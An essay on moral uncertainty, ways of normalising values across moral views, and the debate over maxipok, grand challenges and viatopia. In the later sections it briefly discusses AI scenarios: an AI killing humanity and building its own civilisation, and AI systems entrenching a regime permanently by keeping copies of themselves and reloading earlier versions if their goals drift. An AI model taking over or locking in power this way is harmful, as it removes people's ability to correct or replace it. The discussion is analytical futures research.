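A more elaborate method gives every view's values the same variance, which measures how far values spread around their average. Calculating variance requires a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes that is held fixed for this purpose. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively argue that equalising variance is the best statistical method. They think each view should have an "equal say", make that idea precise in two ways, and show that variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions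 under both.

They also argue against renormalising for each decision separately, because it can lead to circular choices. Suppose three views are equally likely. The first ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When only two options are available, normalising makes the gap between them equal on every view, so the option that ranks higher on two of the views wins. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They therefore normalise once across all the choices a person might face.

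Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that even variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every view a person thinks might be right. This is a serious objection because the method was meant to take all those views into account.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views directly, in pairs. On both the linear view and the view with only a ceiling, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so they plausibly agree about how bad suffering is. The two bounded views agree about every choice between good futures, so they plausibly agree about how good those futures are. Combining these comparisons means multiplying all the linear view's values by 10,000. The utopia is then worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others, while the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the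 others.

The next table shows the average value of each option. The first variance line uses an invented prior of 10% for the best future, 40% for the utopia, 49% for extinction and 1% for the worst future. The second reduces the chance of the worst future to 0.1% and adds the difference to extinction. The units differ from line to line, so values can only be compared within a line.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
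|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best | 0.53 | −332.7 | Safety |
| Gap between the worst and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| Gap between the worst and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Variance, worst future at 1% | 0.63 | 0.74 | Upside |
| Variance, worst future at 0.1% | 0.66 | 0.08 | Safety |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167.5 | 1,667 | Upside |

With the same views and probabilities, either option can come out ahead, depending on the rule. The first rule favours safety because it counts a loss of 10,000 in full against a best future worth 1. The two variance lines differ because they use different priors. When the prior makes the worst future less likely, the view with only a ceiling has a smaller variance, so that view counts more heavily against a 10% chance of the worst outcome. With their own prior, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options close, with safety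 slightly ahead.

Under pairwise comparison, the linear view largely determines which option is better. If the other two views are equally likely, the upside-focused option is better as long as the linear view has more than about an 8% chance of being right. If the view that has only a ceiling is left out, a chance of one in 32,000 is enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill think variance and pairwise comparison are the most plausible methods, and both give linear views extra weight when the choice is between good futures. They conclude that someone who is uncertain between linear and bounded views should probably still be fussy, but they don't argue for this strongly because comparing moral views is difficult.

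### What a larger universe does to the scale

Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this discovery to argue against assigning the best feasible future a value of 1 on every moral view.

In an invented example, someone in 1910 believes that humanity could never settle more than one galaxy and thinks a linear view and a bounded view are equally likely to be right. She must choose between a guaranteed utopia around one star and a 50% chance of a flourishing galaxy, with extinction otherwise. The utopia is worth almost nothing on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded view, for an average of 0.4. The gamble is worth about 0.5 on both views, so its average is higher.

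She then learns that a billion galaxies are within reach. On the linear view, one galaxy is now worth a billionth of the best, so the gamble's value falls to almost nothing. Its value on the bounded view stays at about 0.5, which makes the average about 0.25. The utopia's average is still 0.4, so she now chooses the utopia. Her decision has changed because of galaxies that neither option would affect. It is absurd that the linear view should almost stop mattering to her because there is more of what is good on that view.

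The same objection applies to the other rules that use the best or worst feasible future. Variance normalisation avoids it only if the prior stays the same when she learns how large the universe is. But if she sets the prior without knowing its size, the prior has to include universes far larger than ours, perhaps with unlimited resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that giving views equal influence across all these possibilities might give linear views a great deal of influence in the largest universes and very little in ours.

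The problem comes from setting the best feasible future at 1 under different moral views and assuming that they agree about how much that 1 is worth. None of this counts against using the scale within a single view.

### Dividing by an unknown ceiling

Someone who is certain of one moral view can make a similar mistake if she doesn't know how good the best feasible future is. Suppose that future is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1,000, and she has to choose between two policies.

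| | If the best is 10 | If the best is 1,000 | Expected value | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 9 | 100 | 54.5 | 0.50 |
| Policy Q | 1 | 200 | 100.5 | 0.15 |

Q has almost twice P's expected value, but P's expected share of the best is more than three times Q's. P achieves 90% of the best when the best is 10 and 10% when it is 1,000, while Q achieves 10% and 20% respectively. Dividing by the best makes a unit of value count 100 times as much in the first case as in the second, so P's lead of 8 units in the first case outweighs Q's lead of 100 units in the second.

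Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this reversal because they define a single best feasible future by a percentile of all possible futures. Dividing each policy's value by 1,000 in both cases gives P an expected share of 0.0545 and Q an expected share of 0.1005, so Q stays ahead. Q also stays ahead if each policy's expected value is divided by 505, the expected value of the best future.

The mistake is easy to make because it seems natural to average the shares of possible value that humanity achieves in each scenario. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, expanding alien civilisations might leave humanity with 0.15% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. Averaging the shares would make a well-used galaxy in that scenario count more than 600 times as much as one in a universe without such civilisations.

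If the two columns represented two moral views instead of two possible universes, Q would not be so clearly better. Saying that the best is worth 10 on one view and 1,000 on the other assumes a common unit, and the normalisation methods differ in how they set that unit.

### Measuring from a baseline that varies

Subtracting a baseline doesn't cause this kind of reversal, even if the baseline is unknown. Suppose that doing nothing would leave the world worth 1 if the best is 10, and 80 if the best is 1,000. P then adds 8 or 20, for an average of 14, and Q adds 0 or 120, for an average of 60. Q still leads by 46, because the same expected baseline of 40.5 is subtracted from both. The ranking stays the same for any baseline that the choice doesn't affect, as long as the person maximises expected value.

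It may not work if she dislikes risk in the difference she herself makes, as Greaves and colleagues warn. They argue that a group of people with this attitude can do much less good than they would by taking more risk. Suppose 100 donors could each fund a different project. Exactly one will succeed and save 2,200 lives, but nobody knows which. Each donor could instead save ten people for certain.

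If a donor values her contribution at the square root of the number of people she saves, the certain option is worth 3.16 to her and the risky one 0.47, so she chooses the certain one. If every donor does the same, together they save 1,000 people. If they all chose the risky option, they would be sure to save 2,200 in total, because the risk affects only how many people each donor saves herself.

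Greaves and colleagues think similar reasoning leads donors to split their gifts among several charities even when one of them does more good on average. Splitting makes a donor less likely to achieve nothing. But when thousands of other people also give, it does little to reduce uncertainty about how many people get help overall.

Some people also want to be the one who acts. Greaves and colleagues describe Jacinta, who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah can. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed to do it. Jacinta cares about what she causes, not about how much better things go because of her choice. If she compared the outcomes of jumping in and staying out, she would let Abdullah rescue the child.

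Donors could avoid choosing a baseline by measuring each option against the alternative instead of against doing nothing. But Greaves and colleagues say that this leads to circular preferences if the donors dislike risk in the difference they make. They add that "doing nothing" may not be a clear enough idea to matter morally, which would already be a problem for preferences that depend on it.

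## 2026: the status quo as baseline, and the dispute over aiming at the best

Greaves and colleagues doubt that "doing nothing" is a clear enough idea to matter morally, but it can still serve as a starting point for calculations. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi compare every action with a baseline action that wastes the time or money. They ask whether people who care about the long-run future should follow maxipok and concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes, or whether other work could do as much good.

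### Splitting an action's effect in two

An action can make a catastrophe less likely, or it can make the future better if no catastrophe happens. To separate these effects, let *P* be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and let *K* be the expected value of the future if it does. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the same quantities for the baseline. If the future after a catastrophe counts as 0, the action has an expected value of *PK* and the baseline has one of *P*₀*K*₀. Adding and subtracting *PK*₀ gives

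*PK* − *P*₀*K*₀ = (*P* − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*(*K* − *K*₀).

MacAskill and Assadi call (*P* − *P*₀)*K*₀ the action's existential impact and *P*(*K* − *K*₀) its trajectory impact. One could also split the total into (*P* − *P*₀)*K* and *P*₀(*K* − *K*₀). The advantage of their split is that, because *K*₀ is the same for every action, ranking actions by existential impact means ranking them by *P*, the quantity to be maximised under maxipok.

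They apply the idea to an imagined future in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. Governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without a catastrophe is worth 1 under the baseline, the sums are as follows:

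| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value if humanity avoids it | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it, because it makes catastrophe less likely. But it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

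The verdict doesn't depend on treating the present arrangement as the baseline. If a world government already existed, abolishing it would have an existential impact of −0.0095 and a trajectory impact of +0.0495, for a total gain of 0.04. The two impacts differ slightly in size from those of creating the government, but the total gain equals the total loss from creating it.

Which option is better depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Extinction by bioweapon plausibly has a value near 0, but a future full of suffering could be worth much less. If the catastrophe were more than four times as bad as the ordinary future is good, the world government would be the better choice even though it removes only a 1% risk.

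The result also depends on how long the authoritarian control lasts. If it lasted for a tenth of humanity's future, and value were spread evenly over time, the average loss would be 0.5% instead of 5%, and the world government would be better by 0.005. The loss has to last for more than a fifth of the future to outweigh the gain in safety.

### Why maxipok needs two clusters

Following maxipok would rarely be a mistake if the world-government case were impossible. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption they think maxipok's defenders need. Under Dichotomy, the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and no action can move outcomes outside the clusters. By "value" they mean the difference that intelligent life descended from humans makes to the universe. If Dichotomy held, an authoritarian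 civilisation assigned a value of 0.95 would have to be either close to worthless or not measurably worse than the free one.

To test maxipok, they restate it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action with a near-best overall impact must have an existential impact that is nearly as close to the best. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

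An exception is easy to construct. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a future in which it survives is worth 1. One project raises the chance to 81%, adding 0.01. Another raises it to only 80.2%, adding 0.002, but also makes the surviving future 1% better, which adds about 0.008. The two projects are about equally good overall, but someone following maxipok would rate the first much higher, because the second has only a fifth of its existential impact.

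Dichotomy rules out the second project's extra benefit. If people can shift probability between the clusters, and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between clusters, then nearly all of a good action's effect must come from making catastrophe less likely.

Bostrom's suggestion that many good civilisations would converge on the best course could support this assumption. MacAskill and Assadi compare this convergence to an object that comes too close to a planet to escape its gravity. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90%. But they also consider a case where one immortal dictator ends up with all power. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he doesn't want them to change his mind, and nothing outside him would force his civilisation towards the best.

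Great wealth might make even a dictator generous. The satisfaction people get from spending on themselves usually levels off, but the satisfaction they get from doing good may keep growing in proportion to what they spend. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. Suppose a man's satisfaction is ln(*x*) + *y*/1,000,000, where he spends *x* dollars on himself and *y* on doing good. Once he has spent a million dollars on himself, he gets more satisfaction from giving away the rest. With ten million dollars he gives away 90%, and with a trillion he gives away 99.9999%. If his moral motive were weaker, he would spend more on himself before he started giving, but with enough wealth he would still give away nearly everything.

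MacAskill and Assadi accept that the universe's resources may mostly go to people who always want more of them, but doubt that these people will want what is actually good. Some may want to live as long as possible or collect star systems as a hobby. Many may each want to be the richest person alive, and although any one of them could stop after succeeding, competition would keep them all wanting more. Even people with moral aims may be mistaken about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to the wrong god.

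They find two other defences of Dichotomy inadequate. A low ceiling on value would put many futures close to the top, but the bad ones wouldn't cluster together if suffering has no matching floor. If the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others, futures could still vary in value with the fraction of resources people put to those uses.

### Who gets which galaxies

This last possibility leads to their objection from divided resources. Different groups may settle different parts of space, and some may use their share as well as possible while others waste theirs. If the first groups control 40% of the resources and the rest produce nothing of value, the future is 40% as valuable as the best feasible one. Individuals might also use part of their own resources well and waste the rest. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would improve the future a little, but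 it would not prevent anything that deserves to be called a catastrophe.

A commenter on the forum version thought that dividing resources among enough groups would have the opposite effect. If thousands of groups decide independently, good and bad choices average out, and most futures in which humanity survives end up about equally good. The next table illustrates this by giving each group an equal share of the resources and an independent 10% chance of using it perfectly, with the share worthless otherwise.

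| Number of groups | How good the future is if humanity survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 1 |
| 10 | 35% chance of 0, 39% chance of 0.1, 26% chance of 0.2 or more |
| 10,000 | Nearly always between 0.09 and 0.11 |

Ten groups give a spread of outcomes, which is what MacAskill and Assadi had in mind. With 10,000 groups there are two clusters again, at 0 if humanity dies out and around 0.1 if it survives. But this supports maxipok only if nobody can move the second cluster. Raising each group's chance of using its resources well from 10% to 11% would move that cluster from 0.1 to 0.11, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. The commenter thinks an average over so many groups would be hard to influence. That seems right if the groups form their values independently, but less so if most of them inherit their values from a few governments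 or AI systems on Earth.

MacAskill and Assadi also object that we should be unsure about all of this. Someone might give equal credence to a theory on which futures are worth either 0 or 1 and another on which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She should then think there is a 40% chance the future's value will fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Even if she gives the second theory only 20% credence, the chance is 16%, which is far too high to ignore.

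They notice a gap in this argument. If the best future is worth 1,000 on the first theory and only 1 on the second, every value possible under the second theory is close to 0 on a shared scale, and the values again form two clusters. One might expect such a difference because, if moral facts exist, people will eventually discover and follow them, and because more is then at stake. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the existence of moral facts doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Future leaders could bind themselves in advance so that no argument could change how they use their resources. The answer also depends on how one normalises the theories, as it does in other comparisons between moral views.

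### Whether most lasting mistakes are catastrophes

Some forum comments defended maxipok by questioning what MacAskill and Assadi had refuted. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The right test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. A single world-government case can't settle that, and the commenter didn't think MacAskill and Assadi had shown that their own suggestions would do better in practice.

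Maxipok's defenders can best reply with the same commenter's weaker form of Dichotomy, the claim that most lasting errors leave less than 10% of the value and so already count as existential catastrophes. There may be exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but maxipok would still deal with most of the problem.

The commenter's claim resolves more or less of the problem depending on what "most" means. Suppose 90% of harmful permanent changes leave 5% of the value, and the other 10%, the moderate ones, leave half. The moderate changes then account for only about 6% of the expected loss, so following maxipok means neglecting very little. If the split is 60/40, the claim is still true, but moderate changes account for about 26% of the loss. They could matter even more than that if they are easier to prevent.

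Because the 10% is relative to what would otherwise have happened, maxipok might also overlook some very poor futures. If a surviving humanity can expect to achieve only a tenth of the best, a dictatorship that achieved 5% of the best forever would still leave half of what people could have expected, well above the 10%.

MacAskill and Assadi's argument about divided resources comes closest to answering the commenter. It gives a reason to expect many intermediate outcomes, though it can't show how common they would be. In practice, the two sides may agree on much. If most lasting mistakes are catastrophes, someone who follows maxipok should already care about the rights of digital minds and the design of world governments. The two sides would still disagree about giving up a moderate amount of everything else for a small gain in safety.

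### What could last for ever

All of this assumes that changes short of catastrophe can last. One could defend maxipok by denying this and claiming that wars, dictatorships and moral movements eventually stop making a difference, so that only catastrophes affect the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this defends a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humans survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation wouldn't count as a failure under that rule, so people who followed it would have no reason to work on AI alignment.

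They also think the claim is wrong, and that some values, institutions or distributions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. One reason is that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. A digital official can store copies of itself in many places and reload an earlier version if its goals start to drift. The other is that each group may be able to defend the star systems it settles first, so the original division of space could last.

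Temporary power could matter too if it lasts until the technology is ready. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay in power for twenty more, and then use AI to stay in power forever.

A commenter doubted that an AI's values would stay fixed even if its designers wanted them to, because it would keep learning about the world and new evidence could change how it understood the concepts in its instructions. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which might occasionally let a civilisation escape the AI's control. Even a tiny chance of escape matters over very long periods. If an AI-enforced regime had one chance in a million of ending in any century, it would last 100 million years on average. The world government in the earlier case would then be worth having.

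### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long-run future should work on "grand challenges", not only on existential risks. They define a grand challenge as an event where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of life originating on Earth by at least 0.1%.

That threshold is low compared with the ones philosophers have suggested for an existential catastrophe, such as a loss of half or nine tenths of expected value. The choice about world government exceeds it by a factor of about forty. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, a decision that raises the chance to 80.08% also meets the threshold, as does one that raises the expected value of surviving futures from 10% to 10.01% of the best.

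The bar is relative to the value we expect, not to the best feasible future. If we expect humanity to achieve 8% of the best, including the risk of extinction, then 0.1% of that is 0.008% of the best. Requiring a change of 0.1% of the best would set the bar 12.5 times higher. That would affect which events are listed, but not how much good anyone could do by working on them.

On AI governance, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that countries could agree to limit computing power, so that people have longer to think before they hand control to machines. They also recommend spreading power widely enough that no country or company dominates the institutions that govern AI. They think careful and humble people, rather than ideologues or would-be dictators, should design any institutions that will become permanent.

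For space, they suggest a temporary ban on settlement and resource claims beyond Earth, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. The division of space shows how small a change can meet the threshold. Suppose groups that use resources as well as possible will get 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and everyone else will produce almost nothing of value. Increasing those groups' share to 1.001%, a transfer of 200,000 galaxies, adds 0.1% to the value of the future.

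That figure does not measure whether anyone today could bring the change about. An event can meet the threshold even if no charity or government department has any real influence over it, so the list is a poor guide to where money should go until someone estimates that influence.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* complained that we don't know how to reduce existential risk, because slowing AI down and rushing to solve alignment first are opposite strategies, and each has its supporters. The complaint applies at least as strongly to grand challenges, where people disagree about the goal as well as the method. Another commenter argued that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should become permanent.

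### A tiny share of the best

The debate moved on to the other essays in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited forum readers to ask Moorhouse questions. One reader expected future people to be so different from us that the future would be neutral on average.

In his answer, Moorhouse warned against assuming that a future is barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best, a mistake that is easy to make with his own scale. Today's world with all the pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction, but its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real. The same is true of the common-sense utopia, which achieves 0.01% of the best in the original invented figures.

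Another reader, Rafael, accepted that near-best futures are rare but questioned whether people should aim for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared humanity's task to sailing to a remote island. Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship always passing through better and worse waters, which its crew should work to improve. He noted that, by their own account, humanity will probably never reach the island. He argued that improving the ship would at least make life better along the way, whereas people who aim for the island and miss may end up with nothing.

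Moorhouse agreed that the comparison was misleading, partly because the value of a voyage can depend on the route. He then separated two worries. One is that the policy with the best chance of a great future may do harm whenever it fails. An example would be giving one person all the power and hoping they decide wisely. The other is that such a gamble may have the highest expected value, which would make the whole approach look fanatical. The next table illustrates both worries with invented numbers.

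| Policy | Chance of the best future | Value otherwise | Expected value if the best is 1,000 | Expected value if the best is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 5% | 50 | 97.5 | 547.5 |
| Improve ordinary futures | 5% | 60 | 107 | 557 |
| Spread power and encourage reflection | 6.5% | 50 | 111.8 | 696.8 |
| Concentrate power | 8% | 5 | 84.6 | 804.6 |

If the best future is worth 1,000, concentrating power gives the highest chance of reaching it but has the lowest expected value. Moorhouse thinks nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future. He recommends asking whether an action makes such a future more likely because this often approximates maximising expected value well. That makes this test a rule of thumb, like maxipok, and people should drop it wherever the approximation is poor.

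If the best outcome is worth 10,000 and the other outcomes keep their values, concentrating power has the highest expected value. Moorhouse sympathises with people who would refuse the gamble anyway, and says that the action with the highest expected value needn't be the right one. He hopes the conflict will rarely arise, since concentrated power looks bad both for reaching great futures and for improving ordinary ones.

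### Real alternatives

Rafael's objection has a long history in economics and political philosophy. The economist Harold Demsetz made a version of it in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which criticises Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets spend too little on invention. Arrow had compared markets with an ideal in which inventors can insure against failure and anyone can use an idea for free once it exists. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach". Real markets and governments both fall short of the ideal, and giving ideas away removes much of the reason to produce them. He thought economists should compare the institutions that people could have.

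The same criticism applies to Bentham's Bulldog, who argues that most future value is lost because humanity misses the near-best futures, that hardly anyone works on this, and that working on it is therefore probably good. The size of the shortfall doesn't show that any available project would reduce it. Moorhouse and MacAskill improve on Arrow in one way, since their best feasible future could happen. But at odds of about one in ten thousand, it is still far from the alternatives that a government or donor can choose between.

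Amartya Sen argued in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006), and at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), that we can tell that one society is more just than another without knowing what a perfectly just society is like. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. He also argued that we can't rank societies by how closely they resemble the ideal. A person who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

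The share-of-the-best scale avoids the problem with the wine because it measures value rather than resemblance, but Sen's point about mountains still applies to it. As with the Quality and Safety projects, someone can rank two projects without estimating the value of the best future, as long as neither project affects the chance of reaching it.

But some projects do affect it, and a society's present condition may be a poor guide to where it is heading. Gerald Gaus addressed this difficulty in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), which Rafael recommended to Moorhouse. Gaus pictures possible societies as a landscape where height represents justice and similar societies lie close together. If the landscape has a single smooth hill, people can reach the top by always walking uphill, without knowing where it is. If it has many peaks, walking uphill may leave them on a low one. They face what Gaus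 calls "the Choice" between an improvement close at hand and a route towards the ideal that leads in another direction.

The following row of societies gives a simple example. People can move only one step at a time.

| | A | B | C (today) | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in each period | 55 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 100 |

Moving to B gains 10 immediately but leads away from F. Going to F means two periods in which life is worse than today. If everyone knew these values, the longer route would be worth it after only three periods, when it would have produced 185 units, compared with 180 from moving to B and staying there. For a civilisation that might last a billion years, the temporary losses would hardly matter.

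Gaus objects that nobody knows the values. We understand societies like our own fairly well but can only guess about distant ones, because they would differ from ours in so many ways at once. If F might turn out to be worth only 30, and people couldn't leave once they arrived, the chance that it is worth 100 would have to be above 43% for the journey to beat staying at B in the long run. If they could turn back, a much smaller chance would be enough, because a disappointing journey would mean only a few bad periods. Gaus himself favours an open society in which people with different ideals explore in different directions.

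### Viatopia

MacAskill doesn't want anyone to aim for a detailed ideal either. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, he says we know too little about the best possible future to aim for it directly. Permanently committing to today's best guesses would risk locking in errors we can't yet see.

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes a nearer goal called "viatopia", a state of society from which humanity is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares pursuing it to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to look around. The "long reflection" he and Ord used to recommend, in which a safe and stable world takes its time to work out what would be best, is one form viatopia could take.

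MacAskill contrasts viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. He admires much about this approach, but thinks it will fail when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. People will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer. Someone who only looks for the next improvement can't make that choice well, and may accept quick gains that damage the long-run future.

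A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people later decide to pursue, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill adapts this idea from John Rawls's account of goods that any rational person would want. He adds that people should keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win. He offers the list as an illustration and doesn't say how much of one item to give up for another.

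One reader suggested that markets could lead to the best future, because they don't require anybody to know in advance what it is. Governments would only have to prevent monopolies and tax activities that harm others. Another replied that, in economic theory, markets under ideal conditions only reach a point where no change could benefit one person without harming someone else. A few people could own nearly everything at that point while billions remained poor. The first reader agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

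The first reader also asked when viatopia and protopianism would recommend different actions, since people who solve problems one by one want wealth and safety too. The world government is a good candidate for such a case. It would solve the most urgent problem by removing the 1% risk of extinction, but it would also close off many possible futures. MacAskill's list includes keeping options open, a reason to hesitate that an ordinary list of urgent problems might leave out. But it also includes low risk, so the list alone doesn't settle the case. Someone still has to estimate whether the lost options are worth 5% of the future's value or half a percent, much as in the original calculation.

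Viatopia contains a similar conflict. MacAskill wants it to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its protections for debate and reflection, but that stability would also make any mistakes in those protections hard to correct. The expiring treaties that he and Assadi recommend would let later generations correct such mistakes, but would also give anyone who wanted to end free debate a regular opportunity to try.
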